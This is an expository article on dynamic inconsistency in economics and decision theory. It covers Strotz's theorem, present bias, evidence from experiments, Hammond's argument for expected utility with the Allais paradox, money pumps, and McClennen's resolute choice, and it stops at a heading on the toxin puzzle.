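# Dynamic inconsistency: when today's plan is not tomorrow's choice

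## Discounting, present bias and plans that are not kept

Dynamic inconsistency, which many economists call time inconsistency, occurs when a person makes the plan they think best but later prefers a different choice, despite having learned nothing unexpected in between. For example, a smoker resolves on Friday to quit on Monday, but on Monday would rather quit on Tuesday. One source of this inconsistency is the way people discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the longer they must wait for it. Certain attitudes to risk can also cause it. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what a rational agent should do in this position, and people who design AI agents now discuss the question too.

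A change of plan is dynamically inconsistent only if the person has learned nothing unexpected. Someone who plans a walk but stays home because of a storm that nobody forecast has a reason to change course, and is not inconsistent. Impatience alone is not inconsistency either. A person who takes 100 today over 150 next month may be foolish, but if they would make the same trade at every date, their impatience will never cause them to abandon a plan.

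### Strotz's theorem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, set up the problem in the form that economists still use. A person has a fixed stock of something to consume and must decide how to spread it over time. Standing at time τ, the person judges a plan by adding up the utility of consumption at every date t, each multiplied by a weight:

value at τ = sum over all t of λ(t − τ) × u(c, t)

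The function λ is the discount function: the weight a benefit gets according to how far away in time it is, with λ(0) = 1 for the present moment. (Strotz worked in continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum.)

In Strotz's example, a person may value a glass of champagne on 26 September because that day is a birthday or because it is close. The birthday is part of the utility function u, and its effect is the same in March as in August. Closeness is captured by the discount function λ, which shifts forward with the calendar. The champagne therefore gains weight as September approaches, and only this kind of shift can upset a plan.

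When does it do so? Compare a benefit at some date with a benefit one period later. Seen from a distance of d periods, the later one has λ(d + 1)/λ(d) times the weight of the earlier one. As time passes d shrinks, and a plan that trades the two dates off against each other is safe only if the ratio stays the same all the way down. If the ratio moves at all, some pair of benefits will fall in the gap and swap places. So the ratio must equal one constant, k, at every distance, which together with λ(0) = 1 gives

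λ(d) = k^d

This is exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. (No discounting, k = 1, is a special case.) Conversely, if the weights are exponential, a step forward in time multiplies them all by the same number, so the ranking of plans cannot change. In Strotz's example, exponential discounting gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as in 1956, so the decision made in 1956 stands.

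The theorem assumes that weights depend only on how far away a date is. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the condition without this assumption: people keep their plans whenever the weight of date s, seen from date t, has the form σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ. Someone could discount heavily between 2030 and 2031 and hardly at all between 2031 and 2032, and still keep every plan, provided the relative weights of those calendar years are the same at every date from which the person evaluates them. Among discount functions that depend only on distance in time, only the exponential satisfies this condition.

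### Present bias

Strotz saw no reason why people should discount at a constant rate, and suspected that most of us overvalue what is near. Experiments on animals and then on people later led psychologists to a similar view, with discount rates that are high over short delays and fall as the delay lengthens. Curves of this shape are roughly hyperbolas, and awkward to calculate with. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a simpler stand-in, which Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 for a model of altruism between generations:

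value now = u(now) + β × [δ u(one period on) + δ² u(two periods on) + …]

The weights on the present and each later period are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight on every later period by the same proportion. It measures present bias, the extra weight on the present beyond exponential discounting.

Suppose a person can choose between a reward with a utility of 100 on day 30 and one with a utility of 120 on day 31. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1, so that only β discounts the rewards. On day 0, β reduces the value of both rewards because both lie in the future, but on day 30 it reduces only the value of the later one. The table compares this person with an exponential discounter who multiplies a benefit's value by 0.8 for each day of delay.

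| Discounting | Judged on | 100 on day 30 is worth | 120 on day 31 is worth | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7, δ = 1 | day 0 | 70 | 84 | 120 |
| β = 0.7, δ = 1 | day 30 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Exponential, 0.8 a day | day 0 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 100 |
| Exponential, 0.8 a day | day 30 | 100 | 96 | 100 |

The exponential discounter is very impatient, and a month's delay wipes out almost the whole value of either reward. Yet 120 a day later is always worth 96 per cent of 100 a day sooner, so this person always prefers the 100. The present-biased person is perfectly patient about any two future dates but still breaks the plan. With β at 0.7, this happens for any later reward between 100 and about 143, which the person prefers to the earlier 100 on day 0 but rejects on day 30.

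### Naive and sophisticated choosers

How a present-biased person acts depends on whether they expect to change their plans. A naive chooser, whom Strotz called a spendthrift, makes the plan that looks best now and does not foresee abandoning it. They follow the first part of one plan, reconsider, follow the first part of another, and end up with a lifetime pattern of consumption that, in a phrase Tyson quotes, "makes no sense from any point of view".

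A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and picks the best plan they will actually carry out. They may also be able to precommit, which means removing or penalising a later option so that their later self follows the present plan. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz also gave examples from ordinary life. People paid into Christmas Clubs, which were savings schemes with poor returns, and Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although this meant losing interest. He considered joining the army the most powerful precommitment device open to most people, except perhaps marriage.

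Laibson extended the list of commitment devices to most of what households own. A house, a pension or a stake in a family firm pays off over the years, but its owner cannot quickly turn it into cash. In Laibson's model, a consumer with β below 1 can hold an ordinary liquid asset and an illiquid one, and must start any sale of the illiquid asset one period before the money arrives. This delay lets today's self put wealth where tomorrow's self cannot spend it immediately. American households held domestic assets of $28.5 trillion at the end of 1994, and over two thirds of that was illiquid. The model also implies that easier credit may leave such people worse off, because it gives them access to wealth they had put out of reach.

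It is unclear how much of this is really self-binding. Laibson concedes that people buy houses to live in, and Tyson argues that many retirement plans look more like incentives that employers and governments set up to steer savers than like devices savers built for themselves. For Strotz, the real puzzle was why people do not precommit far more often, and his answer was uncertainty. People who do not know what they will want or be able to get next year have reason to keep their options open rather than precommit.

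Strotz held that sophisticated choosers who cannot commit themselves in advance must give up the plan that looks best and settle for the best one they will follow. He rejected following an old plan merely because it was once optimal; the defence of the resolute chooser, who does roughly that, came later. But his formula for the best plan they will follow was wrong. He reasoned that such a person should behave like an exponential discounter whose discount curve has the same slope at the present moment as their true one. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this does not follow. Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, describes Pollak's alternative, which works backwards. The first step is to find what the person will do at the last decision with whatever stock is left. The next is to find the best choice at the decision before, given that response, and so on back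 to the start.

As an example of the error, suppose someone has 120 biscuits for three days and puts weights of 1, ½ and ½ on today and the two days after. Their utility is logarithmic, so the best split is always proportional to the weights.

- The plan on day 1 is 60, 30, 30. On day 2 the weights on the remaining days have become 1 and ½, so a naive chooser divides the remaining 60 into 40 and 20.
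- A sophisticated chooser knows on day 1 that tomorrow's self will take two thirds of whatever is left. With logarithmic utility this knowledge does not alter the best amount to eat today, which is still 60. The outcome is again 60, 40, 20.
- The nearest three-day equivalent of Strotz's formula uses exponential weights of 1, ½ and ¼, and gives roughly 69, 34, 17. The person would carry out this plan, but on day 1 ranks it below 60, 40, 20.

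The formula yields a plan that the person will keep, but not the best such plan. Pollak refuted the formula with the logarithmic case, in which naive and sophisticated people follow the same path. Encarnacion doubted that Pollak's procedure was the right remedy but agreed that the formula fails.

People who foresee that they will not keep to their plans do not always save more than those who don't. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, solve the saving problem for a family of utility functions with a parameter θ that measures how strongly a person wants consumption to be even over time. When θ is above 1, the sophisticated chooser saves at least as large a share of wealth as the naive one in every period, and when θ is below 1 the order reverses, whatever the shape of the discount function. Savers who expect to squander money later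 may save more to make up for it, or save less because so much will be wasted. The result does not hold once borrowing limits and risky wages are introduced.

### Evidence from people

The best-known evidence for present bias comes from questions people answer in one sitting. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes the psychologist George Ainslie's report that most adults would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, while almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. The economist Richard Thaler made the same point with the example of a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but would choose two apples in a year and a day over one in a year.

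In both examples, people state two preferences on one day, about two different pairs of dates, and no one is observed breaking a plan. Inferring that they will change their minds requires assuming that in four years they will feel about "now" exactly as they do today, which may not be true. A person who is short of money this year and expects to be comfortable later will take the $50 now, prefer the $100 in six years, and still prefer it after four of those years have passed. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes this point about the apples, whose value may differ from date to date. Conversely, someone whose answers are consistent today may still revise them next month. The only direct test is to give the same person the same choice twice, once in advance and once when the time comes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, did this with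 sooner-smaller and later-larger rewards and found at least half of the subjects time consistent.

A more basic worry about one-sitting answers is that they may reflect the difficulty of the sums. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue that this largely explains the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money. In one test, they removed the delay. Instead of valuing $50 in twelve months, participants valued $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4 per cent, which the experimenters would pay at once. Any answer that departs from the exponential one is then a mistake that costs the participant money. The 500 people who did both kinds of task produced nearly the same curve in each, and their answers in the task without delays gave an estimated β of 0.85, which a researcher would ordinarily read as strong present bias. People who were confident in their answers to the real delay questions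 discounted close to exponentially. These results cast doubt on estimates that rest on the shape of the curve, but not on those that compare a choice about now with the same choice pushed into the future, the method Enke and colleagues recommend instead.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, followed people for seven weeks and studied their choices about work instead of money. Money is a poor test because people can borrow and save, so they don't necessarily enjoy cash on the day they receive it. Participants recruited at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows of Tetris. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at several rates of exchange between the two weeks. In week 2, with the first batch due that day, they divided them again. A random draw then determined which of their decisions counted, and a $100 bonus for finishing kept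 pay from affecting when they chose to work.

Of 102 recruits, 80 entered the main analysis. In advance they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2; on the day they assigned 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. The estimated β was 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money, which was tested in a parallel set of choices by most of the same people. A person's bias in one barely predicted their bias in the other. The estimate for work may understate the bias. Reddinger (2025) points out that a choice that might not take effect is not fully immediate, and in a similar experiment finds far greater present bias when the consequence is certain.

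But a week passed between the two choices, and people may have learned something in that time. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) find that revised choices can then prove surprisingly little. For preferences with a single favourite point, the data contradict consistency only if people who ranked one option above another in advance always rank them the other way round later. A shift in the average is not enough, and such complete reversals are rare.

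In Strack and Taubinsky's model, news can look like present bias because the average revision, measured in logarithms, depends on log β plus the average logarithm of how hard next week's work now looks relative to this week's. Take a person with no present bias who expects both weeks to be equally hard and splits the work evenly. On the day, this person learns that next week's work will be either half as hard as today's or one and a half times as hard, with equal chances. The average of log 0.5 and log 1.5 is −0.144, so an analyst who ignores the news will report a β of 0.87, close to the estimate from the experiment with Greek letters and Tetris. The example shows that the size of an average revision cannot distinguish present bias from news. It does not show that the experiment measured only news, because the change in difficulty is invented and rather large, and surprises about the current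 week push the average the other way. Strack and Taubinsky acknowledge that an experimenter can still identify inconsistency by putting a price on people's preferences between the options.

Demand for commitment also helps distinguish present bias from responses to news. A person who changes plans only because of news wants to stay flexible, while a present-biased person who is aware of the bias should want to be held to the earlier plan. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their advance decisions or their later ones would probably count. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 favoured the advance ones. Those 47 had earlier cut their week 2 work by an average of 3.6 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.9 for the others. That link is hard to explain by news alone, and it is the best reason to think that some of the revision was due to present bias. But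 the demand was weak, and 91 per cent preferred to stay flexible when commitment cost 25 cents.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe a field experiment in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 present and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines, and the bank then offered 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a sum the client had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so clients who didn't want to be bound had little reason to open it, but 202 people (28 per cent) did. Women whose survey answers had shown the reversal pattern were more likely to accept; the effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. After a year, savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, a difference of only about $8 per person. Some of that difference may be due to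 the savings goal that each client wrote on the form rather than to the lock.

People who want to commit themselves to a plan do not always choose penalties of the right size. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* (2014) describes another Philippine scheme, in which savers set their own instalment plans and their own penalties for missing a payment. Savings rose on average, but many clients overestimated their self-control and chose penalties too small to keep them to their plans. They missed payments and had to pay the penalties.

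## Hammond's argument that consistent choice requires expected utility

A present-biased person abandons plans as time passes. Attitudes to risk can also lead a person to abandon a plan, even without any delay, when part of a gamble has been resolved and they must choose again. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that a person must rank gambles by their expected utility to choose consistently in all such situations, as the standard theory of choice under risk requires. The core of his proof is only a few lines long, and most of the debate since then has been about whether a rational person must accept its premises.

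### Lotteries and decision trees

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to expected utility theory, a rational person ranks lotteries as if they gave every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and averaged these numbers by probability:

expected utility of a lottery = sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × u(x)

The theory leaves room for caution. If a fifth million adds less utility than the first, a person can reasonably turn down a gamble that pays more on average. But each outcome contributes its own term to the sum, and the size of that term does not depend on what else the person might have won. The independence axiom states this restriction in terms of preferences. For any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability p above zero,

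L is preferred to M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is preferred to pM + (1 − p)N

The mixture pL + (1 − p)N yields L with probability p and N otherwise. If a person prefers L to M, they must also prefer the mixture of L and N to the mixture of M and N at the same odds.

A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events, which branch at points called nodes and end in outcomes. At a decision node the person picks the branch, and at a chance node the branch is random, with known probabilities. A subtree is one node and everything that can follow it. A plan fixes the choice at every decision node, so it amounts to a single lottery over the final outcomes. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of reaching the end of that path.

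### The premises and the proof

Hammond considers a rule that marks one or more branches as acceptable at each decision node. He places three requirements on it.

- The rule covers every finite tree that anyone could build from the given outcomes, with any probabilities except zero.
- The rule marks the same branches in a subtree as it would if that subtree were the whole problem. This is separability: the choice at a node depends only on what can still happen from there, not on branches already ruled out. Hammond's own word for it is "consistency".
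- Trees that make the same lotteries available must lead to the same lotteries. Hammond calls this consequentialism, though it is not the moral theory of that name.

According to *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011), Hammond's wording of consequentialism is stronger than the formal definition he uses in his proofs. That weaker definition is enough to derive independence.

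The derivation uses two trees, which Gul and Lantto (1990) compare in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. In the chance-first tree, the person has a probability p of reaching a choice between L and M, and otherwise gets N. In the choice-first tree, the person chooses at the outset between the mixtures pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N.

Suppose the person picks L when offered only L and M. By separability, they also pick L if they reach that choice in the chance-first tree, so the tree as a whole gives them pL + (1 − p)N. The choice-first tree offers the same two lotteries. By consequentialism, they must pick pL + (1 − p)N there too, as independence requires. The same reasoning in reverse shows that if they pick pL + (1 − p)N over pM + (1 − p)N, they also pick L over M.

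The same premises rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose a person offered two lotteries at a time picks L over M, M over N, and N over L. Offered all three together, they must find at least one acceptable, say L. Now suppose they can either take M or move on to a choice between L and N. The same three lotteries are available, so L must still be an acceptable result. But if they move on, they will pick N, so they can never end up with L. Similar decision trees show that neither M nor N can be the acceptable option.

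A consistent ranking that satisfies independence need not follow expected utility. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives the example of a person who always minimises the chance of the worst outcome and considers the chance of the best one only to break ties. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one but will not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for the second bar. No utility function fits such a person, because any finite gap between death and one candy bar would make some tiny risk worth taking. A continuity condition excludes these preferences. If someone prefers L to M and M to N, they must also prefer a mixture of L and N to M when L is close enough to certain, and prefer M to the mixture when N is close enough to certain. With continuity added, the premises yield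 expected utility.

Hammond has to ban zero probabilities because allowing them would force a person to be indifferent between any two options. A choice that lies behind a zero-probability branch makes no difference to the overall lottery, so anyone who judges it by its consequences must find either option acceptable. By separability, both options would then be acceptable in a direct choice between them. Hammond later readmitted such events by giving them probabilities above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*.

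### The Allais case

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. His prizes were in francs, but with euros and a draw from 100 numbered tickets the options are these:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1m for sure | €1m | €1m | €1m |
| Mixed gamble | nothing | €5m | €1m |
| 11% chance of €1m | €1m | €1m | nothing |
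| 10% chance of €5m | nothing | €5m | nothing |

Many people prefer €1m for sure to the mixed gamble because they don't want to risk leaving with nothing. But they also prefer the 10 per cent chance of €5m to the 11 per cent chance of €1m, since they will probably leave with nothing either way. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u(€1m) is greater than 0.10 × u(€5m), and the second implies the opposite.

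To see how this affects plans, suppose the draw takes place in two stages. An organiser first announces whether the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 11, which has an 11 per cent chance. If it is, the person chooses between €1m for sure and a 10/11 chance of €5m. If it is not, the person gets €1m in a generous version of the game and nothing in a stingy version.

In the generous version, a plan to take the €1m gives €1m for sure, and a plan to gamble gives the mixed gamble. In the stingy version, a plan to take the €1m gives an 11 per cent chance of €1m, and a plan to gamble gives a 10 per cent chance of €5m. People with Allais's preferences therefore plan to take the €1m in the generous version and to gamble in the stingy one.

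But once the organiser has announced a ticket between 1 and 11, the two versions offer the same choice. The person breaks their plan in the stingy version if they now prefer the €1m, and in the generous version if they prefer the gamble. They have learned nothing unexpected, since they knew from the start that they might reach this point. Someone indifferent at this point could carry out both plans, but would still violate Hammond's premises, because independence would make them indifferent in both original choices too.

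### Must a risk that is past be irrelevant?

People with Allais's preferences can keep both plans if they give up separability. They then take the €1m in the generous version and gamble in the stingy one, even though the remaining options are the same in both. Machina defended this way of choosing in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). People reject expected utility because they think the value of one possible outcome can depend on the others. Separability is the assumption they reject, applied to choices over time, so an argument that takes it as a premise will not persuade them. For Machina, a risk someone has already run is gone, like something they have consumed, but it can still affect what they want next.

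His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she still prefers a toss to giving the treat to either child outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. Her choice depends on a branch that is now ruled out, yet it does not seem irrational.

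Gul and Lantto accept Machina's point only in part. They argue that if past risk matters because it leaves people disappointed or elated, it should stop mattering when they can still have what they would have picked at the start and have been offered nothing new. Choosing that original option must then still be acceptable. For continuous preferences that always favour better odds of better prizes, this weaker requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which means that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness also follows from a condition about combining plans. Suppose someone thinks it equally good to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving in the rain and walking in the sun should be just as good. Betweenness restricts preferences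 less than independence does, and is compatible with many observed violations of expected utility.

Defenders of separability can also describe the outcomes more fully. In his 2022 paper, Hammond treats the regret that some theories use to explain risky choices as part of the outcome. On this approach, "nothing, after giving up a certain million" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The generous and stingy versions then lead to choices between different outcomes, so a person may choose differently in them without violating separability. Likewise, the mother can distinguish a treat won in a fair toss from one given as a favour.

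This saves the premises but may leave the theorem with little content, because if outcomes can include anything a person cares about, almost any pattern of choice fits, including the one Allais described. The blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* adds that the proof needs trees in which the same outcome appears on different branches, and lotteries that mix outcomes freely. But no one can receive "nothing, after giving up a certain million" in a tree that never offers a certain million, so with outcomes like this, many of the trees that Hammond's rule is supposed to cover cannot exist. The post proposes to start from someone who cares only about money, for whom the trees are possible, and to adopt expected utility as the simplest general rule that gives the right answers for that person. This is a reasonable suggestion, but it replaces the proof with a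 judgement about which rule is simplest.

Completeness is another weak point, because Hammond builds it into his definitions and does not prove it. The rule must accept at least one of any two options, and if it accepts both, the person counts as indifferent. But people sometimes accept either option because they cannot compare them. In an example Gustafsson discusses, someone cannot rank a free trip to Austin against a free trip to Boston. They may still be unable to rank the trips if the Boston one costs a dollar, whereas a truly indifferent person should then prefer Austin. Under Hammond's definition, the person is indifferent in both comparisons. The theorem then implies that they are inconsistent, since they prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. Anyone who thinks that gaps in preference are reasonable will say the fault lies in the definition, not in the person's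 choices.

Real people also cannot foresee every branch of a decision tree. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) extends Hammond's approach to trees that grow in ways the person cannot fully model in advance, with Odysseus and the Sirens as its motivating example.

### Taking the premises apart

Hammond's 2022 restatement starts from preferences between pairs of lotteries, with a separate set of preferences for each event the person might learn has happened. These preferences are "prerational" if some rule of behaviour, covering every finite decision tree, can be explained as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. Only mistakes that the person could have spotted beforehand count as regrettable in this sense, not bad luck. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which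 seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

The new theorem states that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence as well as a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events with unknown odds. Hammond regards the restatement as "an advance on that earlier paper", according to a forum post with the same title as the 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. The restatement allows the person's plans to change and considers only what they actually do at each node. But what they do in every subtree must still depend only on what is available there. Machina rejects that premise, and the mother who refuses to toss again violates it without having anything to regret.

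Robin Cubitt separated the principles behind Hammond's argument in 1996. According to Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, these include dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of sequential choices to single ones, all of which follow from consequentialism if it applies to subtrees as well as whole trees. The philosopher Edward McClennen had divided Hammond's principle in a similar way in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990).

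The division shows what someone with Allais's preferences can give up. Without dynamic consistency, they make a plan and then break it. Without separability, which McClennen and Machina both reject, they choose differently at identical nodes. Without reduction, they treat the two-stage draw as a different problem from a single draw with the same odds, so their preferences about the single draw no longer determine what they should plan in the trees.

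Giving up reduction is not enough to avoid independence if two other assumptions hold. Sarin and Wakker's *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (1994) derived independence without multiplying any probabilities. It assumed that people fold back a tree, which means valuing each later node on its own and using that value at the node before, and that the order of two chance events makes no difference when no choice comes between them. Its example is an ice-cream seller whose profit depends on the weather and the size of the crowd. Putting the weather first in the tree makes the seller value warm days separately from cold ones, while putting the crowd first separates big crowds from small ones. If both trees must give the same answer, a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman implies that the seller can value every event separately from the rest, which is independence. A seller who folds back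 can avoid this conclusion only if it matters to them whether the weather or the crowd is drawn first.

### Money pumps

Violating a formal principle does not necessarily harm anyone, so money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating independence does. A money pump is a foreseeable series of choices that leaves an agent worse off than another series open to it. Gustafsson opens with an old example about a job candidate who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full one at $5,000, an associate one at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full one to the associate one. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can collect $60 and leave the candidate with the original contract. A candidate who foresaw all the offers might stop in time, so Gustafsson looks for cases in which people know the whole series in advance and still pay.

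In his money pump for independence, people pay to precommit. Suppose someone with Allais's preferences holds the 10 per cent chance of €5m and would choose the €1m at the node. They can pay a small fee to lock in their gamble. If they decline and the ticket is between 1 and 11, they will be offered €1m in exchange for the gamble. They know they would accept, so declining would leave them with an 11 per cent chance of €1m overall, which they like less than their original gamble. They therefore pay the fee, although they could have kept the same gamble for nothing by refusing both offers. In the generous version, someone who would gamble at the node can be made to pay a similar fee to protect the sure million.

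Paying a fee to precommit is a sensible response when present and later preferences conflict, so the fee is a reason to fault the preferences that create the conflict, not the decision to pay.

This pump does not work on a person who is indifferent at the node, but Gustafsson has another that does. It develops a tree that Howard Raiffa published in 1968 and that Gustafsson (2020) had already used against Allais's preferences in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. A fair coin gives the person the 11 per cent chance of €1m on heads and the mixed gamble on tails. After the toss they are offered a swap for a fee, and they will pay it either way, to get the 10 per cent chance of €5m on heads or the sure million on tails. But before the toss, they have a 50 per cent chance of €1m, 5 per cent of €5m and 45 per cent of nothing whether they plan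 to make both swaps or neither, so the swaps cost money without improving the odds. Foreseeing this, the person will pay a smaller fee before the toss to rule the swaps out, even though they could have refused every offer for free.

This money pump needs few assumptions about preferences. Gustafsson also relies on completeness and transitivity to establish the stronger form of independence used in the proof of expected utility. He defends each with other money pumps, whereas Hammond assumes completeness. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. All these arguments assume separability, which he defends against McClennen.

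The Allais lotteries have known odds. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider people who care whether they know the odds. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, whether they are betting on red or on black.

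Now suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell such a person only whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red from either urn pays the same, and so does a bet on black, so the preference for the known urn disappears. If they differ, red from the known urn pays exactly when black from the unknown urn does. At this point there are two possibilities:

- The person no longer prefers red from the known urn to red from the unknown one. Their original preference about red then disappears whichever news they get.
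- The person still prefers red from the known urn. Because the colours differ, this is the same as preferring black from the unknown urn to black from the known one, so their original preference about black disappears whichever news they get.

Either way, the person has a preference that they know they will lose, whatever the news is. They will pay a small fee to avoid hearing the news and then being offered a swap of bets, even though they could hear it, decline the swap and keep their bet for free. A variant of this money pump also works on naive choosers.

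This argument assumes that once someone has learned a fact, their preferences between bets depend only on what the bets pay in the cases that remain possible. Elga and Gustafsson consider this undemanding, and many theories that allow for a dislike of unknown odds accept it. The mother in Machina's example would reject it, because what she wants after the toss depends on the chance her son had before it. Unlike many earlier arguments, this one does not assume the sure-thing principle, which people who dislike unknown odds already reject.

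## Resolute choice against sophisticated choice

Money pumps for the independence axiom rely on separability, the assumption that a person at a node considers only what can still happen. Edward McClennen rejected this assumption in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that a rational person can adopt the plan that is best at the outset and carry it out even where choosing afresh would favour something else. He called this resolute choice. Resolute choosers are dynamically consistent because they do what they planned, but they give up separability because their choice at a node depends on that plan.

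Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, shows that people whose preferences change as options drop away cannot meet three of McClennen's conditions at once. The conditions are dynamic consistency, separability, and aiming for the same outcome whether it takes one decision or several to reach it. Naive choosers abandon their plans, sophisticated choosers settle for an outcome they would have rejected in a single choice, and resolute choosers violate separability.

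### Three choosers in one game

In the stingy version of the Allais game, a person plans to gamble for €5m but will prefer the sure €1m if they reach the choice. Suppose they can pay €1,000 before the draw to remove the €1m option.

| Chooser | What they do | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to gamble, then takes the €1m | €1m | €1m | nothing |
| Sophisticated | pays the fee, then gambles | −€1,000 | €4,999,000 | −€1,000 |
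| Resolute | gambles and pays no fee | nothing | €5m | nothing |

The resolute chooser ends up with €1,000 more than the sophisticated one on every ticket, so anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the resolute chooser's result, whatever they think about risk. The comparison with the naive chooser is less clear, because the naive chooser does far better on ticket 1. The resolute chooser's result is better than the naive chooser's only according to the ranking the person held at the outset.

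McClennen builds his pragmatic argument on cases like this. He judges a way of choosing by how well people who follow it satisfy their own preferences. Resolute choosers get the same gamble as sophisticated choosers without paying to keep themselves from changing course later.

In 1990 McClennen believed that foresight was enough to protect people with cyclic preferences from money pumps. But Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a pump that works even on sophisticated choosers, as long as the exploiter is persistent. A resolute chooser escapes it by settling on an acceptable outcome at the start, if there is one, and refusing any trade that leads away from it.

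According to Verbeek, McClennen claims that resoluteness is superior only where the earlier and later selves agree about what is best. In the game with the fee, both selves would rather gamble without paying €1,000 than gamble after paying it. But if nobody offers to remove the €1m option, the sophisticated chooser foresees taking the €1m and does so. The two selves then disagree, because the earlier one prefers the resolute plan and the later one prefers the €1m. So by McClennen's own standard, resoluteness is superior in this game only when the alternative is a costly precommitment.

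Rabinowicz raises a more general doubt, which is that people can lose out over a series of choices without making any single choice irrationally. Suppose a married couple share their property but trade separately. Of three items, the wife likes y best, then x, then z, while her husband likes z better than y. An exploiter can charge the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, which leaves the couple where they started but poorer. The couple would benefit from coordinating, but neither has chosen irrationally. Rabinowicz thinks the same is true of one person at different times. Self-control is a useful ability that people have to different degrees, but rationality does not require it.

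He therefore proposes "wise choice", in which people consider only the plans they expect to carry out if they adopt them. Someone who knows they will stick to the gamble should plan to gamble and keep the €1,000, but if they know they will give in, they should pay. This is sensible advice for the start of the game, but it doesn't settle what a person has reason to do at the node.

### Commitment or a different preference

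McClennen's writings support two readings of what a resolute chooser does at the node. On one reading, the person still prefers the €1m but gambles because an inner commitment overrides that preference. On the other, the person's preference depends on the whole tree, including the branches they did not reach, so they prefer the gamble in the stingy game but would take the €1m if someone offered them the same choice on the street.

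The two readings differ when a friend enters a person in the draw and the person only learns of it at the node. On the first reading, they will take the €1m, because they made no plan and so have no commitment to keep. If the whole tree matters to them, they will gamble, because they have come through the same 89 per cent chance of getting nothing as someone who had a plan.

Verbeek gives an example of a preference that depends on the whole tree. A person wants to minimize their greatest possible regret, which is the gap between what they receive and the most they could have received from the other bets on offer. They can take bet B now, or turn it down and choose between bets A and C. They have no idea which of three events will occur.

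| Bet | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, all three bets | Greatest regret, A and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

With all three bets on offer, A is the best choice. Once the person has turned down B, a fresh comparison of A and C favours C. But this person cares about what they could have had, which includes B, so they should keep B in the comparison and choose A as planned. They are then resolute without having to act against any preference.

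### The toxin puzzle

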